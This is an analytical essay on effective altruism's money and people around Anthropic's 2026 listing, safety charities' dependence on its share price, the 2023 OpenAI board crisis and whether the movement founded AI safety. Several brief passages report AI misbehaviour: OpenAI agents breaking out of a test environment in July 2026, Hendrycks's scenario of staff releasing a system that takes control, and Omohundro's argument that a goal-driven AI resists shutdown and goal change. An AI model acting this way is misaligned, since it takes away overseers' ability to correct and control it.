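Much of Anthropic's early funding came from people who already donated to AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, invested $500 million the next year. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to help repay customers, Fortune (2025) reported.

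Moskovitz's stake matters because he and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), the largest grantmaker in AI safety. He was a non-voting board observer at Anthropic. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a non-profit so they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, according to a New York Times article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

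The transfer addresses the worry about personal greed, which was probably never the main concern about a couple who give away most of what they have. But the non-profit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. While the non-profit's name is secret, outsiders can't find out who votes the shares, whether it has sold any, or which charities might get the proceeds.

Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Tallinn had gone further in March 2023, when he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Owning shares didn't keep either man quiet, but neither lost anything by speaking, because no pause followed.

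### The founders' pledges and the listing

Anthropic's leaders deny belonging to the movement, but they have long had ties to it. Dario Amodei got involved with the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2008 and wrote a guest post for its blog in 2010 about where to give $10,000, according to *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). In 2023 he said he was not an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, now works at Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

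Anthropic's staff also have ties to effective altruism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* found that nearly 30 of them had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock, 2026) cites a former employee who remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity. He was unsure whether the job depended on his answer. If such questions were common, Anthropic was selecting people who thought about money the way effective altruists do.

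All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth* (Fore, 2026) reported the pledge in January, when Dario Amodei was warning of a concentration of wealth that "will break society". In February investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Forbes estimated that each founder held about 1.8%, which made the pledges worth around $38 billion in total.

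Anthropic went public on 19 November at $83 a share. It raised over $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest listing ever, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). At that price the founders' pledges came to $112 billion, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is 16 times what Coefficient Giving has given away since 2014. Fulfilling the pledges would still leave the average founder with about $4 billion.

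Anthropic will put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund, and it matched early employees' donations three to one. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Employees can still give to whatever campaigns they like, although many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

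Critics of the company care more about the money it raised for itself. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale held alongside it. It can spend this on building AI as soon as it likes. The founders have promised roughly the same amount to charity, but they will probably take many years to give it, and only part of it will go to AI safety.

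### What the share price does to safety charities

A rough calculation shows how far safety charities could come to depend on Anthropic's share price. It uses only the founders' pledges and rests on these assumptions:

- The founders keep their promise in full and hold the shares until they give them away.
- They give away 10% of the pledged shares in the first year. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe used this rate in a widely read projection of AI philanthropy.
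- A fifth of the gifts go to AI safety. This figure is invented. Coefficient Giving's record is a poor guide, since long-term risks got 58% of its grants in 2025, but it expects to give $2 billion in 2026 and send about half of that to GiveWell's recommended charities.
- Taxes, employees' gifts, the company's fund and all other donors are left out.

| Share price | Value of pledged shares | First-year gifts to AI safety |
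|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the offer price) | $56 billion | $1.12 billion |
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion | $2.24 billion |
| $88.91 (close on 20 November) | $120 billion | $2.40 billion |
| $166 (double the offer price) | $224 billion | $4.48 billion |

Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $27 million a year for AI safety, more than Open Philanthropy gave RAND in 2023. If only a tenth of the gifts went to safety, every figure in the last column would halve, but the charities' income would still rise and fall with the share price.

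If Congress passed a law to stop companies training larger models, and Anthropic's share price fell by 30% as a result, safety charities would lose about $670 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving spent on all long-term risks in 2025. A safety charity director who campaigned for the law would therefore be campaigning for a large cut in the field's income. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone should accept that loss at once, and a pause might make some of the spending unnecessary. But people who would lose a lot from a pause tend to find the arguments against it persuasive, and they can do so in good faith.

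The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* adds that if a serious accident caused AI shares to fall, the money for investigating accidents would shrink when it was most needed. The article's example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents and had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Most of its money has come from Facebook shares, so Redwood's investigation was fairly well protected from a fall in AI shares.

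Donors can reduce the problem by selling early and putting the money into other investments, although even a broad stock market fund now holds a lot of AI stock. But some don't want to sell. Transformer reported in March that buyers were struggling to find Anthropic employees willing to sell their shares, because many employees thought the company was worth more than investors were paying.

### Who gets the grants

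Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. She has said publicly that Coefficient Giving does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, itself a Coefficient Giving grantee.

The missing grant is consistent with Elmore's explanation, but a grantmaker might also think that protests don't work or that a pause is unenforceable. Open Philanthropy's doubts about regulation go back to 2016, before Anthropic existed, which weakens the claim that the investment caused the reluctance. Elmore's concern still stands, however, because a funder that was already sceptical of regulation now has a financial reason to stay that way.

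Transformer expected the new Anthropic money to follow a similar pattern, with PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, a non-profit founded by David Krueger, probably getting little, while groups that test models or do alignment research could receive a lot. That could happen even if no donor thought about the share price, because people who believe that nobody should build advanced AI tend not to work at Anthropic, and those who do work there will mostly fund charities they agree with, as donors everywhere do.

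Karnofsky's work at Anthropic gives the critics stronger evidence. He led the February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for when to add safeguards or slow down. In a post about the new version, he argued for getting companies to take more steps that reduce risk but "don't slow them down". He also acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review its safety claims.

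Some of those non-profits have prepared for this. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI, two of Anthropic's sharper critics, had no published policy on gifts from AI company employees.

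### Hendrycks on utilitarians inside the companies

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, makes an argument that does not depend on anyone in the movement owning shares in AI companies. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published in AI Frontiers the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he argues that many influential people at AI companies are total utilitarians or lean that way. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, no matter who enjoys it.

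The argument is that if AI systems can feel pleasure, a total utilitarian must count their pleasure equally with ours. If a machine can also get more pleasure than a person from the same electricity, total pleasure is highest when machines get the electricity. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have discussed a compromise in which these digital minds receive 99.99% of resources and humans receive 0.01%. Hendrycks replies that a utilitarian who had to choose between machines and humans would almost certainly choose the machines.

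Hendrycks doesn't claim that anyone at Anthropic is planning human extinction, and he allows that perhaps no one there would endorse it. In the scenario he calls an "insider threat", voters decide that humans must stay in control of everything, but a few employees believe that AI systems would govern better. These employees see the vote as a permanent loss of future happiness, so they release a system that can take control and accept some risk that humanity dies out. He thinks that companies will depend less on individual staff once AI can do most AI research, and that the government should then block utilitarians' influence.

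This is a fair criticism of total utilitarianism, and philosophers have made similar points for decades, but it is poorly supported as a description of the people at AI companies. Hendrycks cites marriages, shared houses and past membership of the movement, which show who knows whom rather than what they believe. His figures come from a guess by one Berkeley researcher, Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. The most striking quotations about handing over control come from two writers who have worked at Forethought, a think tank, and neither runs an AI company. Respondents to the movement's 2024 survey were also neutral on longtermism on average, which one would not expect from committed total utilitarians.

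The remedy would require officials to decide which ethical beliefs disqualify a person from working on AI. That should worry most people more than it worries moralists who merely echo others' views. Hendrycks would prefer AI systems to follow common-sense morality, and he offers a theory called Eigenism, in which we care about others in proportion to how closely we are connected to them. The theory implies, as most people would expect, that parents care more about their own children than about other people's. Without further limits, it also seems to let people care less about strangers of another nation or race.

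A more modest version of his worry is reasonable. Someone who could accept a future run by AI will probably fight less hard for a permanent human veto than someone who finds the idea appalling. Companies could ask their senior staff whether they would accept such a future and publish the answers.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public. The statement had over 1,000 signatories within a week.

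*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the centre's three charges against Anthropic. The first is that the company warns that AI capable of improving itself could escape control, yet presents the same technology to investors as an advantage. The second is that in February it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The third, that it lobbied to weaken safety bills, is also relevant to the bill Anthropic drafted itself.

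The dropped promise is the most damaging of these, because one would want a company that calls itself careful to promise to stop even if nobody else does. Anthropic had defended its record in September, after Coxon's resignation, by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That may well be true, but it compares Anthropic with its rivals, and the signatories think the whole industry is reckless.

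The signatories would not agree on what should happen to Anthropic next. They included Elmore; Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Émile Torres, who considers effective altruism a dangerous ideology; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the movement to build AI as fast as possible. A few also had commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic, such as Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Hendrycks himself had advised xAI.

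The statement is also some evidence against the charge that the movement's money keeps recipients from criticising AI companies. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, whose executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also signed. People from these organisations attacked a company in which the movement's biggest donor had invested, just before the listing. But those grants came from a fortune made at Facebook, and the critics are predicting what charities will do once they depend on money made at Anthropic.

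### OpenAI's board in November 2023

People with links to the movement once tried to overrule the head of a frontier AI company. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four directors voted to remove him. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. The others were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

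The board had the formal power to do this. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its independent directors held no shares in the company. But they had not prepared the staff or Microsoft, the main investor, and they explained their decision badly. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. Sutskever changed sides within three days. Altman returned in under a week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

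Defenders of the movement can point out that Toner and McCauley used the greatest power anyone outside OpenAI's management had over the company, and that Toner reportedly told executives that even the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission. People too close to a company to restrain it would be unlikely to act this way. Critics can reply that the attempt failed completely. Open Philanthropy had treated a board seat as a main benefit of its 2017 grant to OpenAI, but when directors used their power, employees with shares to sell defeated them in five days. The board also approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined, but the offer suggests that the directors wanted a different company in charge and were not trying to stop the technology.

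Both sides would like the episode to show more than it does about willingness to slow AI. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the board had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, so the breakdown in trust is hard to separate from concerns about safety. The directors' lack of shares matters more for judging Anthropic. It meant that they had no fortune to lose, while most of OpenAI's employees did and sided with the company.

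### Staying inside, and Bengio's call to leave

The main reply to all these critics is that if companies are going to build advanced AI anyway, careful people inside them can make the work less dangerous. They can study models that outsiders cannot fully inspect and tell the public what is happening. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted their own safety frameworks, which is decent evidence that one company's practice can influence its rivals'. But the policy now also supports the critics' case, because Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure and dropped the part that would have put it at the greatest disadvantage.

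Research inside companies has mixed effects too. Davis argues in Jacobin that several lines of safety work have improved performance more than safety. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The technique made chatbots more helpful and better behaved, which also made them much easier to sell.

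In an open letter in Transformer on 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer, asked safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. Bengio (2026) grants that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicts with the aim of releasing the next model. He also rejects the argument that a company must reach self-improving AI before China or a less careful rival does, because he thinks no country or company is ready to build it safely.

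Much of the letter is about self-deception. Bengio writes that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he loved his work and needed to believe it was harmless. He quotes Coxon's description of Anthropic as a place where people accepted that the race was happening and focused on making their own part of it as safe as possible. Bengio has an interest of his own, because he wants recruits for LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, to which Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million. But LawZero has no shareholders, and what he is asking people to do would not make him rich.

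Whether a researcher should leave depends largely on who would take over the work. The departure changes little if the company can hire someone equally careful. Otherwise, the next model may be tested less well, unless the company delays the release because of the gap. Leaving does more good when many people leave together or speak publicly after they go. Coxon left alone, and within four days Dario Amodei was asking AI companies to slow down. Coxon would probably have achieved less by training models for another year. Yet people listened because he had worked at two of the companies and because Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, confirmed what he said. His resignation therefore supports leaving at some point, but it is weak evidence that researchers should never join.

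### What to watch after the listing

The useful evidence in this argument will come from decisions that could cost Anthropic's shareholders money. Gifts to malaria charities and more money for alignment research will not settle it, because both sides expect plenty of each.

The restrictions on employees' shares mostly end in spring 2027. If donors then sell quickly and diversify, the charities they support will depend much less on Anthropic's share price. If many newly rich employees resign and criticise the company, money was probably keeping some of them quiet, but the movement's critics will have been wrong to think it would do so permanently.

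Grants to groups that want to stop the companies would be a more direct test. PauseAI US is small, so even a few million dollars from Anthropic's staff or Coefficient Giving would be hard to reconcile with Elmore's account. If these donors keep refusing, they could publish their reasons, and outsiders could check whether the donors apply the same standards to groups the companies find less troublesome. Moskovitz and Tuna could also name the non-profit that holds their shares.

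Outside reviewers will face a test the first time one of them says that Anthropic should withhold a profitable model. That reviewer's income from Anthropic's employees over the following year would show whether the employees are willing to fund a reviewer that gives unwelcome advice.

The hardest test would be a bill that let the government halt the training of a dangerous model, if Anthropic opposed it. If charities that depend on Anthropic money lobbied for the bill anyway, and donors kept funding them, Elmore and Williams would have to withdraw much of their charge. If those charities stayed neutral or objected to the bill's drafting, the critics would have the evidence they lack today.

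## The defence that nobody else was working on the problem

Defenders of effective altruism answer many of these charges by arguing that, for about ten years, hardly anybody else would work on the dangers of advanced AI, so a government that later wanted an expert was likely to end up with an effective altruist. On this account, the shared funders and familiar names that critics have traced through Washington need no sinister explanation.

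### The argument and the people who make it

Sella Nevo gave the clearest version of this defence in December 2023, when he directed a small centre at RAND that studied biological threats and new technologies. He told a reporter for VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone who had spent long in the field had quite likely come across them. Nevo had a stake in the matter, since he had written on one of the movement's websites that he was excited about "almost anything EA-related", and Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025) helped to fund his centre.

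Samuel Hammond, an economist at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had less to gain from making this defence. He pointed out in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Brendan Bordelon's Politico article from the same month, that groups such as Open Philanthropy had begun building a policy network nearly ten years earlier, "when it wasn't on anyone's radar".

Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2026, thinks that without "those pioneers" nobody would take AI risk very seriously even now, eNCA reported. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) credits the movement with having "founded the field of AI safety", though he admits to "slightly conflating" effective altruists with rationalists and with people who expect AI to end in disaster. Transformer more cautiously describes a field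 that "labored almost alone for close to a decade".

As an argument, the defence goes like this:

1. From about 2012 to 2022, few people outside the movement worked on the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.
2. Governments that wanted advice on this risk therefore had to get much of it from people with ties to the movement.
3. We would therefore expect to see such ties whether or not anyone was trying to capture policy.
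4. So the ties are not evidence of capture.

Defenders usually add that the movement earned its influence by being right about AI before most experts were, and that it pushed nobody aside because it paid for research that public funders would not support.

### How many people there were

In 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out, Nick Bostrom guessed that about six people in the world were working full-time on how to control a very intelligent AI. In 2022 there were a few hundred.

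| Year | Estimate | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | About 6 | Full-time researchers on controlling superintelligent AI (Bostrom's guess) |
| 2022 | About 300 | Technical AI safety researchers |
| 2022 | About 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000 | Everyone working directly to prevent an AI catastrophe, including on policy (80,000 Hours' estimate) |

At face value, these figures show that the number of technical researchers grew fiftyfold in eight years, or about 63% a year. That rate is very rough because the definitions differ. But on any of these figures, the field was tiny compared with machine learning as a whole, where a single conference, NeurIPS, accepted more than 2,600 papers in 2022.

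These estimates mostly come from people in the movement or close to it, who counted the kinds of work they recognised. Their counts would usually leave out a university researcher who studied how tiny changes to a photograph can fool an image classifier, or an engineer who proved that an aircraft's software could never enter a dangerous state. That is defensible, because these people were not trying to prevent human extinction, but a government that wanted to test AI models could have used their skills. Nancy Leveson of MIT, for example, had been studying software accidents since the 1980s, including massive overdoses that a radiation machine gave to cancer patients.

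This weakens the second step of the argument more than the first. Few people worked on AI catastrophe, but many more knew how to make complicated machines safe. Greenwood's parody about drones depends on the same point, since its imaginary government hires bloggers even though aviation already has experienced safety engineers.

### Warnings from outside the movement

The warning that Victor Zhenyi Wang quotes comes from Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay in *Science*, which describes the alignment problem in almost its modern form. Wiener reasoned that a machine may act faster than people can follow, so by the time we notice it doing the wrong thing, it may be too late to stop it. He concluded that we had better be sure the purpose we give it is the one we really want. The AI pioneer Arthur Samuel published a rebuttal in the same journal within months, arguing that machines have no will of their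 own and only carry out their programmers' instructions.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, added the idea of runaway improvement in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beat people at every intellectual task would also design machines better than people could. It could build a better successor, which could build a better one still, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

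Neither essay led to a research field. The next big step came in 2008, three years before the movement had a name, when the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" that an AI can behave dangerously without having a dangerous goal. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't win while it's off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, which would help it play better, and to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would win fewer games if it had a different one. Omohundro was not an effective altruist, but he knew the people around Eliezer Yudkowsky and had spoken at the Singularity Institute's conference the year before.

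Also in 2008, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional society, set up a panel on AI's long-term future. The association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, brought together leading researchers, who met in California in February 2009. Most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen or that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, but they recommended more research on predicting and checking what complex systems would do. The panel complicates both sides' arguments. Leading academics had considered the problem before effective altruists did, so it is wrong to say that nobody had, but most of them then went back to other work.

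Shane Legg finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008 and co-founded DeepMind two years later. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Like Omohundro, he was outside effective altruism but had long been in touch with Yudkowsky's circle.

The most important academic was Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who began to take the problem seriously in about 2013. The next year he, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek warned in a newspaper article that the creation of AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last. Russell had built his reputation through decades of mainstream research, without the movement's help, but his centre at Berkeley owed a great deal to its funding. According to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Open Philanthropy first gave the centre $5.5 million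 and had added another $11 million by the end of 2023.

American officials had worked on AI too. In VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, Mark Beall, the Defense Department's former head of AI policy, recalls that the Pentagon wrote a policy on responsible AI and "invested heavily in AI safety". His point is fair but limited. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required that people be able to exercise judgement over autonomous weapons' use of force. But the directive is about weapons that malfunction or hit the wrong target, which is a different problem from an AI that outwits its developers.

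Whether effective altruists were the "only" people working on the problem therefore depends on who counts as one. Campos and Schiff, who treat the rationalists as a separate subculture, credit MIRI and Bostrom's institute with most of the early influential articles. If rationalists and academics are counted separately, effective altruists did not found the field. Its biggest donors in the early years were Peter Thiel and then Elon Musk. Alexander's claim holds only with the conflation he admits to. Effective altruists did supply most of the money and many of the recruits that turned a handful of researchers into several hundred. A weaker version of the first premise is true, which is that from about 2015 to 2022, most people who worked full-time on AI catastrophe outside the companies belonged to the movement, took its money or came from the rationalist circle that overlapped with it.

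### The gap left by public funders

AI risk was on a few politicians' radar, contrary to Hammond's phrase, but they saw no reason to act or thought the subject would not win votes. In October 2016 the Obama White House discussed superintelligence in a report on AI and concluded that the worry should have little effect on current policy. Hillary Clinton wrote the following year that visits to Silicon Valley during her presidential campaign had alarmed her about AI, and that her staff lived in fear that she would start talking about it in public.

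Public money did go to related problems. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme to make AI systems' decisions easier to explain. But Transformer reports that federal agencies have "a limited appetite for alignment research". For example, when the National Science Foundation opened a programme on the safety of learning systems in 2023, Open Philanthropy helped to pay for it.

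This claim is largely true for the years before ChatGPT. In 2016, a researcher who wanted to study how to control a future superintelligence could not easily have got a federal grant, so the movement's money did not displace public money. It may still have displaced other ideas, since a field with one large funder tends to study what that funder finds interesting.

### Whether others would have acted after ChatGPT

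OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year governments were holding summits on AI safety. If they would have done this without effective altruism, the movement deserves less credit than its defenders give it.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best case for thinking that others would have taken up the problem without effective altruism. He had already heard the warnings by 2015, when he told Bostrom at a meeting in Britain that he kept working on AI because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". He changed his mind in early 2023, for reasons that came mostly from his own research. Chatbots could explain why a joke was funny, which he had thought was a long way off. He had also come to see that digital models have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies can learn different things and share them by exchanging weights. He would very probably have reached this view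 even if Open Philanthropy had never existed.

Yoshua Bengio also became alarmed after ChatGPT, but he has written that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years. So he already had arguments to return to, and people who had long thought about them.

It is harder to know what the two men would have done next. In May 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement, and Open Philanthropy funds the center. When the British government set up its taskforce that spring, it could consult people who had already worked on testing models for dangerous abilities. Without the movement, ministers would probably still have been worried, but they would have had fewer tests and fewer people to run them.

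Effective altruism therefore most likely affected the timing of policy. Britain announced its taskforce about five months after ChatGPT appeared and its AI Safety Institute after about eleven. Suppose, for illustration, that training the staff and developing the tests from scratch would have taken two years longer. A similar institute would then have opened in late 2025, after AI companies had released several more generations of models. By their own standard of counterfactual impact, effective altruists should claim credit only for the institute opening two years earlier.

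The European Union offers a rough comparison, because it started writing its AI law before ChatGPT. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some over the next two and a half years, while campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute pressed for them and ChatGPT made the gap obvious. Both probably contributed, but nobody can say exactly how much. China has few effective altruists, yet a government-backed safety framework published there in September 2024 included the possibility of people losing control of AI. Chinese officials had by then attended the Bletchley summit, so they may have picked up part of this worry from the same sources.

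Some sceptics add that everybody already knew about dangerous machines from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). But decades of such films led to almost no research. They may even have discouraged it, since AI researchers did not want to look as if they believed in killer robots.

Brandes's claim that nobody would take the risk seriously today is therefore hard to believe. The weaker claim that fewer people would have been ready to act on it in 2023 is much more plausible.

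### Whether the movement kept other people out

A shortage of outside experts would be a poor excuse if the movement had helped cause it. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks the movement drove some people away. He studies systems safety, the kind of expertise that Greenwood says governments should seek. He first met effective altruists while studying at Berkeley, and he told Bordelon that billionaires' money had spread the movement's ideas there, singling out the grants to Russell's centre. He no longer describes his work as AI safety because "it's a tainted word now".

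Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, makes a more general objection in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He thinks many technologists disagree with the movement but have no funding or organisations to make their case. If so, officials may hear mainly from effective altruists because they can afford to be in Washington, rather than because there are no other experts.

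Grants can also change what people study. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said her superiors at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had repeatedly pressed staff to focus on global catastrophes, partly to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the funder's first grant in 2016. Other critics spoke to Bordelon anonymously because they feared losing funding. Their fear is evidence of the funder's power, whether or not it would have punished them.

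The timing limits this objection, because academics stayed away from AI risk long before anyone had grants to offer them. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Open Philanthropy made its first large grants for AI risk in the mid-2010s, so those grants cannot explain why so few people worked on the problem in 2012.

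They may help to explain why the field was still so narrow ten years later. Campos and Schiff note that the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson called it a "near-monoculture" in 2023. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, told Transformer that he had to vet strangers from scratch and found it much easier to hire people he already knew. That preference is common among employers, but in a small field it can keep outsiders scarce even after many have become interested.

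Money also drew in some academics, on the funders' terms. "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza," Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote in 2024 about the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do.

### Whether early work on safety sped up AI

Early work on a problem deserves credit only if it did not make the problem worse. In a 2022 essay for *Wired*, *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety*, Timnit Gebru accused the movement of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

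This has some merit. Sam Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in artificial general intelligence and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise traces the founding of OpenAI to the writings of people who feared AI. Yudkowsky is a rationalist, so effective altruism can't take all the blame for OpenAI or all the credit for founding the field of AI safety. But Open Philanthropy did give OpenAI $30 million.

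Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a better example, because defenders and critics both cite it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists it first among the movement's achievements in AI and calls it the breakthrough that many people think made ChatGPT possible. Paul Christiano was the lead author of the original paper, and some of the volunteers who first supplied the feedback came from rationalist and effective altruist circles. People who wish ChatGPT had arrived later would consider the technique a harm.

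If safety researchers helped bring ChatGPT forward, it is also harder to judge what would have happened after its release. Hinton and governments would have become alarmed sooner as a result, with less time to prepare before then.

Christiano argued in early 2023 that the technique had made a fairly small difference to the pace of AI, because developers could have got much of the same benefit from simpler methods. He may well be right. But if defenders discount the movement's harms because somebody else would have caused them, then to be consistent they should also give it less credit for useful safety research that companies would have had to do anyway to sell reliable products.

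Nobody has convincingly weighed the movement's benefits against its harms. A commenter called elifland, replying to a copy of Alexander's essay, agreed that the movement had done some very good things but did not think Alexander had shown that it was good for the world overall. One of his reasons was that most highly engaged effective altruists consider global catastrophic risks the most important cause. A bad enough effect on AI could therefore outweigh, by their own values, the 200,000 lives that Alexander credits the movement with saving, mostly from malaria.

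### "The AI people have been right a lot"

The claim that the movement was right early has won over some former critics. Dylan Matthews covered a 2015 effective altruism conference for Vox, where Bostrom, Russell and Musk appeared on a panel about AI. He worried that a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from the world's poorest people, for whom it could do so much. By 2026 he thought he had been obviously wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he now trusts their silence much less. Matthews works for Coefficient Giving, so he no longer judges the movement as an outsider.

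Alexander (2026) makes a similar case in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, using the record of Pinker, a psychologist and prominent sceptic. He recalls a 2022 debate about why GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. Alexander expected larger models to get past such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they would not, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

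The people who worried about AI were clearly better at forecasting how capable it would become than those who dismissed their concerns, but their record is less impressive in detail. A 2020 report for Open Philanthropy put the most likely arrival of transformative AI at around the middle of the century, which now looks too late. MIRI had expected progress to depend on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and it announced in 2020 that its main new line of research had largely failed.

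Someone can also be right about what AI will be able to do and wrong about whether people can control it. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 support the view that AI systems can do harmful things nobody asked them to do, but we can't infer from them how likely AI is to kill everyone. Someone who has correctly predicted ten years of progress deserves a hearing on that question, but nobody has had practice at forecasting human extinction.

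Choosing the right policy takes more than recognising a problem early. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, years before most of his colleagues took the idea seriously. In 1939 he helped persuade the American government to work on an atomic bomb, and in 1945 he petitioned it not to use the bomb on Japanese cities without first giving Japan a chance to surrender. His foresight in physics was a good reason to listen to him both times, but it could not settle whether either policy was right.

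People who saw the danger of AI early also disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, Anthropic's founders decided to build frontier models themselves, and Holden Karnofsky thought in 2016 that regulation would probably do more harm than good. If seeing the danger early made someone an authority on policy, the authorities would contradict each other. Around 2018 to 2021, some people in AI safety worried that effective altruists were seeking influential jobs without knowing what they would recommend.

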